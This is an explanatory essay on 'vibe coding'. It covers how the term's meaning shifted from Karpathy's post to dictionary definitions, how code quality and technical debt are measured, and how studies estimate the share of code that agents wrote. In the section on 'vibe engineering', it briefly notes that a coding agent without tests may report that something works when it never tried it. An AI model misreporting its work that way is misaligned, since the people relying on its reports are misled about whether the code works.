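# Vibe coding: what the term means, how much of the code a model must write, and whether the software is worse

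## How software is written with a model, and how its quality is measured

Vibe coding means building software by telling a language model what the program should do and accepting the code it returns. In the strict sense, the person doesn't read that code. The term dates from February 2025. Critics allege that software made this way has more features and code than anyone asked for, looks finished but has little working functionality, and is poorly designed, which makes it hard to change later. Checking these claims requires measuring code, and most of the available measures were developed when people wrote all of it.

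### From a request to a running program

Suppose the owner of a small web application types "add a login page" into a coding agent, a language model with tools that let it read and edit files and run commands. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the documentation of one such agent, describes a loop of gathering context, acting and verifying. The agent searches the repository, a project folder that also keeps the history of every file, for the existing pages and the list of users. It edits or creates several files, then runs the project's tests, small programs that check whether a given input produces the expected result, such as an error for a wrong password. If any test fails, it edits again. The loop can run for dozens of steps without the owner typing anything.

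How much the owner sees as the agent works depends on a setting. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent asks before every file edit and every command. As of late 2026, interactive sessions start by default in an automatic mode, where a separate classifier reviews most actions and blocks risky ones without asking the owner. Unless the owner changes the setting, the agent makes most edits without a person reviewing them first.

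When the agent stops, the owner can open the diff, a line-by-line list of what the agent added and removed. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes a smaller request, for a like button, in which the agent also edits the code, runs the tests and hands back the result for a person to check. A programmer who remains responsible for the code checks it by reading the diff, while a vibe coder in the strict sense opens the page in a browser, logs in once or twice and moves on.

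The changes then go into a commit, which GitHub defines as an individual change to a file or set of files. GitHub hosts the repositories in most of this research. Each commit records its author and time, and some also carry a "Co-Authored-By" line. Agents such as Claude Code add this line unless the user turns it off, and researchers rely heavily on it to find generated code. In a team, the commits go into a pull request, a proposal to add them to the shared version. Colleagues review it, and if they approve, someone merges it. If the login page turns out to break something, the team can revert it by making a new commit that undoes the old one.

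Someone building alone can skip pull requests and review, so public records of pull requests are a better guide to how teams use agents than to vibe coding in the strict sense.

### What the measures count

Here is a login check of the kind an agent might write, in the language Python:

```python
def can_log_in(name, password, users):
    for user in users:
        if user["name"] == name:
            if user["password"] == password:
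                if not user["locked"]:
                    return True
    return False
```

It works, but it scores badly on cognitive complexity, a measure of how hard code is to follow that comes from Sonar, the company that makes the analysis program SonarQube. Campbell's *Cognitive Complexity, Because Testability != Understandability* gives the rules: add a point wherever the code departs from straight top-to-bottom reading, add more when these departures are nested, and ignore shorthand that makes code easier to read. The loop adds 1 point, and the three `if` lines add 2, 3 and 4 because each is nested one level deeper than the line before, for a total of 10. Joining the three conditions with "and" in a single `if` lowers the score to 4 without changing what the function does.

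There is decent evidence that the score reflects how hard code is to read. *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity* (2020) pooled about 24,000 ratings of 427 code snippets and found that higher scores go with longer reading times and with code that people judge harder to understand. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies, reports mixed evidence on whether the score is linked to how *correctly* readers understand code. It also reports that in a comparison of 787,562 human-written and generated functions, complexity scores carried little information once the researchers accounted for size. A high score therefore reflects tangled control flow, but also partly length. The score also misses the worst flaw in the fragment above, which compares the typed password directly with a stored one. The site must be keeping its passwords as plain text, so anyone who copies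 the user list has all of them.

Static-analysis tools read code without running it and issue warnings about lines that match their rules. They catch slips that a tired reviewer would overlook. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which GitHub Copilot replaced a number with a named constant but never defined the constant. The program failed when it ran, and the error stayed in the repository for over three weeks. Liu and colleagues analyse each file immediately before and after a commit, and attribute a warning to the commit only if the warning is new and sits on a line that the commit changed.

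The main weakness of static analysis is false alarms. Lenarduzzi, Lujan and colleagues (2021), in *A Critical Comparison on Six Static Analysis Tools*, ran six analysers on 47 Java projects and had two people check a sample of the warnings by hand. Only 18% of SonarQube's warnings were correct. Checkstyle reached 86%, mostly by reporting trivia such as indentation, and the tools rarely flagged the same problem. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) reports a much lower false-alarm rate for SonarQube, about 30% of 1,000 warnings, but an automatic classifier sorted the warnings and people checked 291 of its decisions. The gap suggests that the rate depends heavily on what the judge accepts as a problem. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) defends the measure by arguing that false alarms cancel out when a study compares code authors using one tool and one language, because they affect every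 author equally. That seems mostly right, but it fails where a rule wrongly flags a habit that models have and people lack. The paper identifies one Python naming convention as exposed to this problem.

Duplication is simpler to measure. SonarQube reports the share of lines in repeated blocks, and *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) gives its usual threshold for a repeated block as ten consecutive statements or 100 tokens (single words or symbols of code). This detects copied and pasted code but misses, for example, two login checks that do the same job but are written differently.

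The easier way to measure security flaws is to search the code for risky patterns. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) looked for eight kinds, including passwords typed into the code and database commands assembled from user input. Pattern search can cover thousands of projects, but a match does not prove that an attack would succeed, and the search misses flaws that depend on context. The plain-text passwords above, for example, match none of Kraishan's eight patterns. Small errors in a pattern can distort the results. An early version of one matched ordinary import lines as well, which inflated its category about 150-fold. Dedicated scanners also miss many flaws. Kadam cites a test in which the scanner CodeQL found 27 of 120 confirmed Java vulnerabilities. The harder method is to run real attacks against the working program. This finds flaws that an attacker could use, but only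 if someone thought to write the attack. It must be combined with tests of function, because a program that does nothing would pass every attack test.

Reverts come closest to a direct judgment of the code by the people who own it. Kraishan followed merged pull requests for 90 days and looked for commits whose messages marked them as reverts. This method misses changes that someone rewrote without labeling the commit a revert. Kraishan also counted follow-up commits per changed line, which makes large changes look better. Two follow-ups come to 4 per hundred lines for a 50-line pull request, but 0.4 for a 500-line one.

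It is easy to check whether a project has tests, and doing so identifies projects with no automated checking at all, but it doesn't show whether the tests check anything that matters. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025) warns that generated test suites are often unstable and incomplete. Carefully written tests also leave gaps. Kadam notes that when researchers extended the tests of one standard coding benchmark eighty-fold, pass rates fell by as much as 28.9%.

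All of these numbers become less informative once a model is working to improve them. Kadam fed an analyser's warnings back to four models for repair and compared the result with picking the best of several attempts. The repaired code did better only on the analyser's own count of issues, and a second language model, acting as judge, rated it lower in every case. Model judges are not very reliable either. In one benchmark Kadam cites, their readability scores correlated with human ratings at 0.25 for Java and 0.02 for Python, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

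### Technical debt and the three alleged faults

Researchers usually intend these measures as a proxy for technical debt, the extra future work caused by code that was quick to write but is hard to change. Ward Cunningham introduced the metaphor in 1992, writing that "shipping first-time code is like going into debt" (quoted in *Managing Technical Debt*). Fowler (2019) gives an example in *Technical Debt*. A feature that would take four days in a tidy program takes six in a messy one, and the two extra days are the interest. Cleaning up first takes five days, which loses time if only one feature is coming (nine days against six) but saves a day if three are (17 against 18).

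Fowler's account implies that technical debt creates extra work only when somebody changes the code, so a messy program that nobody will touch again creates none. It also implies that nobody can measure technical debt objectively, because that would require knowing how long the same work would have taken in a cleaner version. Warning counts and complexity scores are proxies for the debt.

Of the three alleged faults, the proxies measure too much code fairly well. Researchers can count lines, measure duplication, compare the length of a model's change with a human change that solves the same task, and mark edits unrelated to the request. Length alone is weak evidence of a fault, since input checks and tests also add lines. Excess features are much harder to count. If the agent adds a password-reset form and a "remember me" box to the login page, a reader can see that the owner did not ask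 for them, but whether they are bloat depends on whether users need them, which cannot be measured from the code.

Shallow polish has no direct measure, because a repository does not record how finished a page looks or how that compares with how well it works. Security scans and the presence of tests give partial evidence. *Vibe Coding in Practice* reports industry teams' experience of early products that "look done" but fail basic security scans, with secrets written into the code or no authentication. Other gaps, such as a "forgot password" link that leads nowhere, are found only when somebody clicks.

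Measures of complexity, duplication and warnings can reveal weak design, but only within functions and files. For a login page, the most important decision may be whether to write password handling from scratch or use an established library, and a program can get that wrong while scoring well on all three measures. The closest thing to a good measure of design is how hard the program is to change. Kadam describes a benchmark, SlopCodeBench, that tests this by making agents repeatedly extend their own code. Reverts and follow-up commits in real projects give rougher evidence of the same thing.

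### Kinds of study, and who is compared with whom

The evidence comes from four kinds of study.

- A controlled test gives models set tasks and measures the output. Researchers know exactly which model wrote what, but the tasks are usually small, and there is often no user changing their mind halfway through. Most such studies also look at one thing at a time: of the 628 that Kadam reviewed, all of them tests of ways to improve generated code, 70 measured any quality beyond the one they set out to improve.
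- A before-and-after comparison follows real projects as they adopt a tool. Projects change anyway, so a careful study also follows similar projects that did not adopt it. If warnings rise by 40% among adopters and by 10% among the others, the tool gets the blame for the difference (these numbers are invented). He and colleagues worked this way with Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. They point out that the projects without Cursor may have been using other AI tools, so the result is Cursor against ordinary practice, not against no AI.
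- An audit takes finished applications and scans or tries them. It is the most direct look at what vibe coders actually ship. What it often lacks is a set of comparable human-written applications, and without one a count of flaws is hard to interpret.
- Surveys and first-hand accounts reach things that no program can count, such as why somebody accepted code unread. Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Coding*, a review of research on the practice, found that what people report about themselves diverges from independent measurement, and that effects tend to shrink when studies measure more broadly.

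The choice of comparison group can reverse a result. In *Beyond Simpson's Paradox*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 33,596 pull requests that five coding agents opened between December 2024 and July 2025. They asked whether pull requests with a co-author line, which they read as a sign of human involvement, were merged more often. Overall, teams merged 53.8% of those with the line and 79.8% of those without it, which makes it look as if human involvement made a merge less likely.

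But about two thirds of the pull requests came from a single agent, OpenAI's Codex, which had a high merge rate and almost never added a co-author line. Copilot and Devin nearly always added one and had lower merge rates overall. The pooled comparison was therefore mostly between Codex and the other agents. For four of the five agents, pull requests with a co-author line were merged more often than those without one. For Copilot, the rates were 47.4% and 6.2%.

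That answer did not hold up either. When Yu and colleagues compared pull requests within the same repositories, Devin's advantage shrank from 33.5 percentage points to 1.6. Copilot's advantage remained in that comparison, but it fell to 4.8 points, a difference that could be due to chance, when they excluded pull requests with only one commit, many of which were unfinished drafts. Only 38 of Copilot's remaining pull requests lacked a co-author line, so the comparison could have missed a moderate effect.

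Comparisons of generated with human-written code have the same problem. Kraishan used the same collection of agent pull requests and compared them with human ones from the same months, drawn from repositories where agents also worked. This controls for differences between projects but not between tasks, because people choose which jobs to give an agent. If they hand over the easy ones, the agent's code will look better than it is.

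## What people mean by "vibe coding"

People disagree about which software is vibe-coded, and that has to be decided before comparing it with anything else. The term comes from a post on X by Andrej Karpathy, who co-founded OpenAI and once ran computer vision at Tesla. O'Toole (2025), in *Word: vibecoding, vibe coding*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, dates the post to 2 February 2025.

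Simon Willison's *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)* (2025) quotes Karpathy's post in full. Karpathy described dictating requests to Composer, Cursor's built-in agent, which was running one of Anthropic's Sonnet models. He asked for changes as trivial as halving the padding on a sidebar because he was too lazy to find the right line himself. He accepted every change and no longer read the diffs. When an error appeared, he pasted the message back in without comment, and that usually fixed it. When it didn't, he worked around the bug or asked for random changes until it went away. The code grew until he would have had to read it for a while to understand it.

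He thought this was "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects", and he was amused that it mostly worked. But he did it less often than the post suggests. Seven weeks later he told Willison that he rarely vibe coded fully, and that he usually still looked at the code, added complexity slowly and tried to learn how the pieces worked. On the post's first anniversary, in a look back that TeamDay's *From Vibe Coding to Agentic Engineering* reproduces, he called the post an offhand thought. He said models in early 2025 were weak enough that people mostly used vibe coding for fun, demos and exploring ideas.

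The post describes asking for software in plain language, not reading the code, judging the result by running it, and doing this only where failure would do little harm. The later definitions differ mainly in which of these they keep.

### How the meaning widened

The meaning began to broaden within weeks. On 6 March 2025 Willison told a journalist that someone who has reviewed, tested and understood every generated line is using the model as a "typing assistant" and is not vibe coding. By 23 March, Willison was complaining in *Semantic Diffusion* that people used the term for any code a model writes. The title is Fowler's 2006 phrase for what happens when people pass on a well-defined new word without checking what it meant. Willison blamed people who hadn't read to the end of Karpathy's post, where Karpathy mentions throwaway projects.

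He later offered a better explanation while writing about a different term. He argued that people infer a term's definition from its words, and that the inferred definition is the one that sticks. "Vibe coding" suggests programming in a relaxed mood, and nothing in the phrase indicates that it concerns code review.

Dictionaries also define the term more broadly than Karpathy did. Merriam-Webster added it to its slang pages in March 2025, according to Wikipedia's article on vibe coding. Merriam-Webster's *Slang* defines it as "writing computer code in a somewhat careless fashion, with AI assistance", which mentions carelessness but not leaving the diffs unread. Collins made "vibe coding" its Word of the Year for 2025. Its lexicographers had seen use of the term surge since February in their 24-billion-word collection of texts, The Independent's *What does vibe coding mean?* (2025) reports.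 The Collins definition, quoted in Kolirin's *‘Vibe coding’ named Collins Dictionary’s Word of the Year* (2025), covers any use of AI, prompted in natural language, to help write computer code. Under that wording, a programmer who asks a chatbot for one function and studies it line by line is vibe coding, although Karpathy had described nearly the opposite.

By February 2026, Osmani was calling "vibe coding" a "suitcase term" that people applied to both weekend hacks and disciplined professional work (*Agentic Engineering*, 2026).

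### The strict definition

Willison's definition, "building software with an LLM without reviewing the code it writes", is the one most often contrasted with this drift. He considers model-written code to be software development if a person has reviewed it, tested it thoroughly and can explain it to somebody else. A library in which a model wrote every line is therefore not vibe-coded if its developer read and understood it. Under this definition, the authorship share, the percentage of lines or commits attributed to a model, does not affect whether software is vibe-coded.

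Fowler (2026), in *Vibe Coding*, takes nearly the same position. A vibe coder tells a model what to build, tries the result and asks for changes, "without looking at any of the code". Fowler emphasizes the part of Karpathy's post about forgetting that the code exists. In Fowler's view, ignoring the code lets people with no programming knowledge use the technique, but it also causes problems with security, correctness and maintenance. The Open Source Security Foundation gives the bluntest definition. Its glossary entry (last modified in March 2026) defines vibe coding as accepting generated code without reviewing or understanding it, and adds that code no longer counts as vibe coded if a human reviews it at all.

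These three agree about the clear cases but don't settle the ones in between. Fowler's wording excludes anyone who looks at any of the code. The glossary excludes anyone who reviews the code, but doesn't define a review. Willison describes a person who reads nothing and a person who can explain everything, but says little about the many people who glance at a few lines and move on.

All three attach warnings, but these aren't part of the definition. Somebody who builds a payment system without reading the code is still vibe coding in the strict sense. Willison wants vibe-coded projects to be low-stakes. He tells beginners to be careful with passwords and access keys, private data, requests that burden other people's servers, and services that charge by use. He had heard of people running up thousands of dollars in charges on a service with no billing limit. Fowler would limit the technique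 to disposable software used only by its author or a small group who accept the risks. Willison also likes the practice. By March 2025 he had published more than 80 experiments made this way, and he didn't want the term to become an insult.

### The broad definition

In the broad sense, vibe coding is any development in which a person steers in natural language and a model writes and revises the code, whatever the level of review. The fullest account of it is a review from Tampere University in Finland. Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Coding in Software Development*, read 266 sources dating from January 2022 to September 2026. Of these, 76 were peer-reviewed and 190 were "grey" literature such as blog posts, preprints and videos. They describe the practice with four features:

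1. The developer expresses intent mainly in natural language.
2. One or more language models write the code and revise it over several rounds, as the developer steers with further prompts.
3. Line-by-line review of the code is reduced or absent.
4. The developer accepts or rejects the result mainly from how it behaves.

The first two features are the minimum definition, and all four together make the stricter form, which Siddeeq and colleagues trace to Karpathy. They counted a source as directly about vibe coding if it used the term and studied people doing it, regardless of how much those people reviewed the code. Sources that never used the term had to show all four features, because the first two also fit ordinary AI-assisted programming. Only three of the 146 sources in the direct group qualified on features alone. The review is therefore good evidence of how people use the term and much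 weaker evidence of how many people leave their code unread.

Sorting the sources was hard even with a written rule. Two of the reviewers independently classified 67 sources as directly about vibe coding, close to it, or background, and they agreed on 69%. That is 0.37 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. They then rewrote the rule and agreed on 88% of a sample of 80, or 0.79 on the same scale.

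The review also sorts sources' conceptions of vibe coding into six kinds. The percentages add up to more than 100 because one source can use several.

| How the source conceives of vibe coding | All 239 sources that define it | Peer-reviewed (65) | Grey (174) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning natural language into code by prompting | 69% | 80% | 64% |
| A social practice or culture, guided by feel and flow | 58% | 40% | 65% |
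| Agentic or semi-autonomous development | 33% | 31% | 34% |
| AI assistance to a programmer | 24% | 31% | 22% |
| Development by people without programming training | 14% | 12% | 14% |
| Work in a code editor built around AI | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Academic authors mostly treat vibe coding as a technique for producing code. Practitioners are about equally likely to treat it as a technique or as a way of working, with little planning and a lot of intuition. Development by non-programmers, which is probably what many newspaper readers picture, appears in only one source in seven.

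Siddeeq and colleagues also grade how well the sources support each conception. When they dropped every source that was not directly about vibe coding, the grades for prompting, agentic development and AI assistance fell from strong to moderate, and the grade for AI-based editors fell to weak. Some of the apparent consensus therefore comes from writing about AI-assisted programming in general. They conclude that the boundary between vibe coding and AI-assisted programming is still unsettled.

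People also disagree about how much the model does by itself. One interview-based study in the review found that some developers equate vibe coding with handing the whole job to an agent, while others use the term for engineering with an agent's help, in which they still inspect and edit code by hand. Siddeeq and colleagues define a spectrum from "pure" vibe coding with minimal review to structured validation with automated tests and a human reviewer. They note that their sources describe more checking than Karpathy did. Of the 157 relevant sources that describe a way of working, 69 report a pipeline of tests or other validation. That may partly reflect the selection rule, which included anyone who used the term.

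### What self-described vibe coders do

*Vibe coding: programming through conversation with artificial intelligence* (Sarkar and Drosos, 2025) examines the practice through recordings of programmers at work. Sarkar and Drosos searched YouTube and Twitch between 17 March and 2 April 2025 and found 35 videos, totalling nearly 36 hours. They wanted recordings that covered most of a session with few cuts, in which the programmer thought aloud while working on a realistic project. Six qualified, but one became unavailable on Twitch before the analysis. Two of the remaining five were halves of the same project, which left four programmers and about eight and a half hours of video. Sarkar and Drosos relied only on the programmers' own descriptions to decide whether they were vibe coding.

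All four checked the code lightly, jumping from place to place instead of reading line by line. They looked at how much of the screen was green (added lines) or red (deleted lines), whether the code called the right function, and what the model had written in its comments. One programmer accepted a large batch of changes within two seconds because he could see that they were what he wanted. He also regularly rejected suggestions that relied on functions that did not exist.

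The other three varied. A woman adding members' features to a live gaming website reviewed the changes even for a simple information page, and a viewer objected that "code review is not vibe coding". A man building a tool for job applicants defined vibe coding as not digging into the code, but later said he didn't believe in blindly following the AI. A man making an animated diagram came closest to Karpathy. He refused to fix an error by hand because the post had told him not to, though he did notice that the model was drawing everything from scratch when a ready-made library probably existed.

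The recordings cover only four people, all experienced programmers performing for an audience. That could have changed their behaviour in either direction, since a streamer may want to look careful or may want to keep the video moving. The spring 2025 models they used needed a lot of correcting, so people may well check less now. Still, none of the four was vibe coding by Fowler's wording, and the recordings are hard to reconcile with the idea that the term ever had one settled meaning.

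### What each definition is good for

The best argument for the strict definition is that risk and responsibility depend on whether somebody read the code. A competent programmer who read the login check discussed earlier would see the problem, which is that it compares the typed password with one stored as plain text. Someone who only tried the page with a right and a wrong password would see a login that works. Reading the code therefore determines whether such flaws have any chance of being caught before release, and whether anyone can answer for the program when it fails. Willison worries that the loose usage gives people a false idea of what responsible AI-assisted programming can achieve. It can also mislead in the other direction, if a beginner hears that professionals now "vibe code" their products but not that they read the result.

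The main weakness of this definition is that outsiders can't tell whether anyone read the code, since a repository only records who committed a line and sometimes which agent wrote it. Researchers who study thousands of projects therefore rely on what developers say about themselves or on numerical cut-offs for the share of code a model wrote. People also change their habits within a project. The man with the animated diagram, for example, accepted code quickly at first and became pickier as he went on.

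The broad definition follows usage, as dictionaries do and researchers often do. Sarkar and Drosos give a good reason for this. They were unwilling to tell a self-described vibe coder that he was mistaken, because that would have meant enforcing a norm the community had not yet agreed on. Willison had published one two days into their search, but one person's norm is not a community's. A definition that excludes all four of their programmers, and Karpathy himself on most days, also risks describing something that hardly anyone does. Many non-programmers may do it, but none appear in the recordings.

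The broad definition becomes less useful as more programmers rely on models. Fowler observes that since late 2025 many programmers have had models write all their code. If steering a model in plain language is enough, these people are all vibe coders, and the term comes to mean little more than "programming". Asking whether vibe-coded software is worse then amounts to asking whether today's software is worse than older software, which is a reasonable but different question.

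The strict definition seems clearly better for judging quality, because it separates software that somebody checked from software that nobody did. The broad one is still necessary for reading the research, since most papers that use the term "vibe coding" don't limit it to unread code. A defect rate measured on pull requests that a team reviewed is weak evidence about an application whose maker never read the code.

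### "Vibe engineering" and "agentic engineering"

In October 2025, Willison proposed "vibe engineering" as a first, half-joking name for the careful counterpart to vibe coding, in which experienced professionals work fast with models and remain accountable for what they produce (Willison, 2025, *Vibe engineering*). By then he knew credible engineers who ran several coding agents at once. He found that this rewarded old habits: good automated tests, written plans, documentation, careful version control and a culture of code review. An agent without tests, for example, may report that something works when it never tried it.

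The name "vibe engineering" did not last. Osmani thought "vibe" had too many bad associations, and asked readers to imagine telling a chief technology officer that they were "vibe engineering" the payment system. In the first week of February 2026, Karpathy suggested "agentic engineering" instead. By 23 February, Willison had added a note to his essay conceding that Karpathy's term was winning out. Fowler calls much the same practice "agentic programming".

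Agentic engineering is professional work in which coding agents write most of the code and an engineer answers for its quality. Writers differ over what answering for it requires:

- Osmani asks the most. His engineers write a specification before prompting, review every diff and run a full set of tests, and if they can't explain what a module does, it doesn't go in.
- Gutowska (2026), in *What is agentic engineering?*, written for IBM, asks for engineering expertise in directing and overseeing agents. She also describes vibe coding broadly, as prompting AI tools for code instead of writing it by hand, and presents agentic engineering as building on it.
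- Willison, in *What is agentic engineering?*, a chapter of an online guide, defines the practice as developing software with the help of coding agents. Review isn't in that sentence. It comes in when he distinguishes unreviewed prototypes from code whose author has brought it up to production standard.

So the new term has the same ambiguity as the old one, though less of it. Osmani says it makes a clear distinction, and it does for people who read every diff.

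### When a careful engineer stops reading

In an essay of 6 May 2026, *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like*, Willison admits that he himself no longer reviews every line his agents write, even for production systems. For example, he doesn't read the code for a JSON endpoint, a web address that runs a database query and returns the results in a standard format. He is confident that Claude Code will get this right, with tests and documentation if he asks for them.

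In March 2025 his golden rule was never to commit code unless he could explain exactly what it did. In the May 2026 essay he still calls vibe coding for other people "grossly irresponsible", because they are the ones the bugs hurt. By his own definition, though, the endpoint is vibe-coded, and he says he feels guilty about it.

He defends the practice by comparing it to a large company, where one team uses another team's image-resizing service without reading its source code. They read the documentation, try the service, and look at the code only when something breaks. He has begun to treat agents in the same way. He acknowledges that the analogy fails in one respect, because an agent, unlike a team, has no reputation to protect and can't be held to account. He also suspects himself of what safety researchers call the normalisation of deviance, in which each skipped check that turns out fine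 makes the next one easier to skip, until skipping one causes a problem.

The analogy has another gap, which he doesn't mention. Somebody on the image-resizing team has presumably read the image resizer's code, but nobody has read the endpoint's. The agent ran tests on the endpoint, which provides some assurance, but it also wrote those tests.

The strict definition still works for sorting code, because the endpoint falls clearly on one side of the line. But the example weakens an assumption that came with the definition, that people who don't read their code also don't care about it. In 2025 the two went together well enough that Willison could treat them as one thing. Willison didn't read the endpoint's code, but he chose the task, knew what a correct answer would look like, and will be the one to fix it if it fails. Fowler's one-sentence definition describes him, though Karpathy's phrase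 about forgetting that the code exists doesn't.

It also suggests that whether anyone read the code is a less reliable guide to risk than it used to be. Agents have written routine endpoints correctly many times, so skipping the review of one is less risky than skipping the review of a login system that handles passwords, whoever asked for it. Better models probably widen the range of code that is safe to leave unread, but the person skipping it has to know which code that includes, and Willison bases his guesses on 25 years of experience.

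In his essay, he says he can now produce a repository with a hundred commits, a polished description and thorough tests in half an hour. It looks identical to one made with great care, and even he can't tell the difference in his own projects. He now cares more about whether somebody has used the software, preferably every day for a couple of weeks.

### Five cases

The table applies the two definitions to five invented but ordinary cases.

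| Case | Strict sense | Broad sense |
|---|---|---|
| A café owner who can't program describes a booking app, tries it in a browser and puts it online | Yes | Yes |
| An engineer has an agent write every line of a library for handling dates, reads each diff and can explain all of it | No | Yes |
| An engineer has an agent write an endpoint and its tests, sees the tests pass and merges the code unread | Yes | Yes |
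| A programmer skims the coloured diffs for a few seconds each, rejects some and accepts the rest | Disputed | Yes |
| A programmer writing a program by hand asks a chatbot for one function, reads it and pastes it in | No | Depends on the wording |

The café owner's app is easy to classify but raises safety concerns. It holds customers' names and phone numbers, so it fails Willison's low-stakes test, and the owner has no way of knowing what to check.

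The definitions differ most on the date library. A model wrote all of its code, but the strict definitions exclude it, and most people would call it agentic engineering. If it is counted as vibe-coded, vibe-coded software will look better than if it isn't.

Code checked only by tests is Willison's endpoint. It counts as vibe-coded in the strict sense because nobody has examined the code, only what the program does when it runs. It would still count if the engineer had written the tests herself, though the result would deserve more trust because she would have decided what "working" meant. Some engineers will dislike having this case in the same category as the café owner's app, but the definition was not meant to measure skill.

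The programmer who skims the code is one of those Sarkar and Drosos describe. Under Fowler's definition, he isn't vibe coding, because he looked at some of the code. The Open Source Security Foundation's definition excludes him only if a few seconds counts as a review. Willison wouldn't fully call it vibe coding, but he wouldn't accept the code under his golden rule either. It probably makes sense to ask what the skim could have caught. It might catch a call to the wrong service, but it would probably miss a password stored as plain text.

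The broad definitions also disagree about the pasted function. It qualifies as vibe coding under Collins's wording because the programmer used natural language to get AI help with code, but not under the minimum definition that Siddeeq and colleagues use, because the programmer worked mainly by writing code and the model revised nothing.

The second and third cases could look the same in a public repository. Both would show the same agent's name on the commits, a tidy history and a full set of passing tests, and only the engineer would know whether anyone had read the code.

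## How much of the code must a model have written

There is no agreed percentage. Teams that use the share of code a model wrote as a stand-in for unread code each set their own cut-off. Two large datasets of vibe-coded work use 90% and 99%. Another is based on what makers call their own projects, whatever the share. A team that measures agent use across GitHub calls it "pervasive" in a project once agents account for more than 20% of commits, but that team isn't trying to identify vibe coding.

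### Three rules and the datasets behind them

Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, wanted applications that an agent had built from scratch, as opposed to older projects with some generated features. They arrived at their dataset, VibeApps, in three steps:

1. They searched GitHub for traces of two tools, Claude Code and Lovable, a platform that builds applications from a description. Claude Code leaves a folder named `.claude/`, and Lovable puts its name in a page's metadata. The search found 74,800 repositories.
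2. They kept applications and tools that looked substantial, with 500 to a million lines of code, at least five files, 10 to 5,000 commits and an introductory page of at least 100 characters. Tutorials and documentation dropped out, which left 38,078.
3. They kept a repository only if an agent had made the first commit and agents accounted for at least 90% of the commits and at least 90% of the lines. That left 9,041, or 12% of the original number.

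The condition on the first commit catches cases that a percentage misses. If an engineer writes a 500-line core by hand and an agent then adds 20,000 lines, the agent has written nearly 98% of the code, but a person decided how the program is organised.

Deng and colleagues chose 90% after inspecting repositories. Below that level, they still found non-trivial logic that people had written. A higher threshold would have excluded projects in which people had only edited the introductory page or updated library versions. Both reasons are sensible, but they rest on judgment rather than a natural gap in the data, so it would be useful to know how much the findings change at 80% or 95%.

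Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, classify sessions, meaning single conversations with an agent, instead of whole projects. Their data come from developers who installed Entire, an open-source tool that logs these conversations and links them to commits. By September 2026 they had almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public repositories. They sort them into three modes by the agent's share of the committed lines:

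| Mode | Agent's share of committed lines | Share of sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Vibe coding | At least 99% | 41.1% |
| Collaborative | Above 0%, below 99% | 33.9% |
| Human-only | 0% | 25.0% |

In the human-only sessions, the agent wrote none of the lines that the developer committed, but it did other work, such as explaining code, finding a bug or handling version control.

On average, agents wrote 55.3% of the committed lines, but few sessions are close to that average. In two thirds of sessions, the agent wrote either nothing or practically everything. This makes the exact cut-off less important, because lowering it from 99% to 95% would reclassify only some of the remaining, collaborative third.

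*Do Vibe-Coded Projects Contain Tests?* (Hora, Montandon and Petrillo, 2026) identifies vibe-coded projects by the presence of "vibe-coded" or a variant spelling in a GitHub repository's description or topic tags, and sets no minimum percentage of model-written code. The search was limited to unarchived repositories created in February 2025 or later with at least five stars (a star is a GitHub user's bookmark). The researchers then went through the matches and removed guides, collections and anything else that wasn't software, which left 335 projects.

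Hora and colleagues considered using authorship to identify vibe-coded projects but rejected it. Developers may not disclose that they used an agent, and they may commit its code under their own accounts. Even where the agent's work is visible, it doesn't show whether somebody vibe coded the project or used an agent within ordinary engineering practice. Hora and colleagues therefore accept that they miss many vibe-coded projects so that they can be more confident in the ones they include.

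But that confidence depends on what the makers meant by the word. Dictionaries and much of the research use it broadly enough that a developer who read every diff could honestly apply the label. The label is also a public admission, so someone selling a product has a reason to leave it off. Hora and colleagues acknowledge that developers who use the label may differ from those who don't.

The two datasets probably contain different kinds of software. The typical VibeApps repository has about 8,250 lines in 100 files, with a little over eight days between its first and last commits. About 96% of the VibeApps repositories are web applications. The self-labelled projects have a median of 35 commits and nine stars, and Python is as common among them as TypeScript, which programmers use mainly for the web. Rust, which is popular for fast command-line tools, is not far behind. Hobbyist programmers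 may well account for much of the difference, though neither team surveyed the makers.

### How researchers work out who wrote the code

Any percentage depends on a method for deciding which lines are the model's, and every method makes mistakes.

The usual starting point for detecting an agent's work is the mark it leaves in a commit, such as a co-author line, a footer with the tool's name or the agent's own account as author. Liu and colleagues wrote rules for 29 tools and found marked commits in 6,699 repositories with at least 100 stars. These marks are usually right. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) hand-checked samples from a collection of more than 180 million repositories. All 92 commits they sampled from agents' own accounts in the April 2026 data were genuine, as were about 90% of the 95 they found by searching commit messages. The mistakes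 included some commits by people named Claude.

Missing marks are the more serious problem, and they have causes other than a switched-off co-author line. In *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) also found instruction files that forbid the agent to ever sign its commits. Some agents never sign, and some developers let the agent edit files but make the commits themselves. In their 2025 data, more than 40% of the projects with some trace of an agent had none in the commits.

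If an agent writes every line of a project but the developer turns off the co-author line for 15 of its 100 commits, the project scores 85% and misses the 90% cutoff. VibeApps therefore over-represents developers who kept the default settings. They may also be less experienced, which would make the dataset look worse than vibe-coded software in general, but nobody seems to have tested this.

Marks can also be lost when a team merges code. Many teams squash a pull request, combining all its commits into a single new one, and this often removes the agent's name. Khosravani and Mockus compared their count of commits with a separate count of pull requests. OpenAI's Codex had opened 814,522 pull requests, but its mark appeared on only 843 commits. Claude Code had 850,157 marked commits and only 5,137 pull requests. Searching only for Claude Code's account, and not for co-author lines and footers,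 would have found just 28,154 of its marked commits, about one in thirty.

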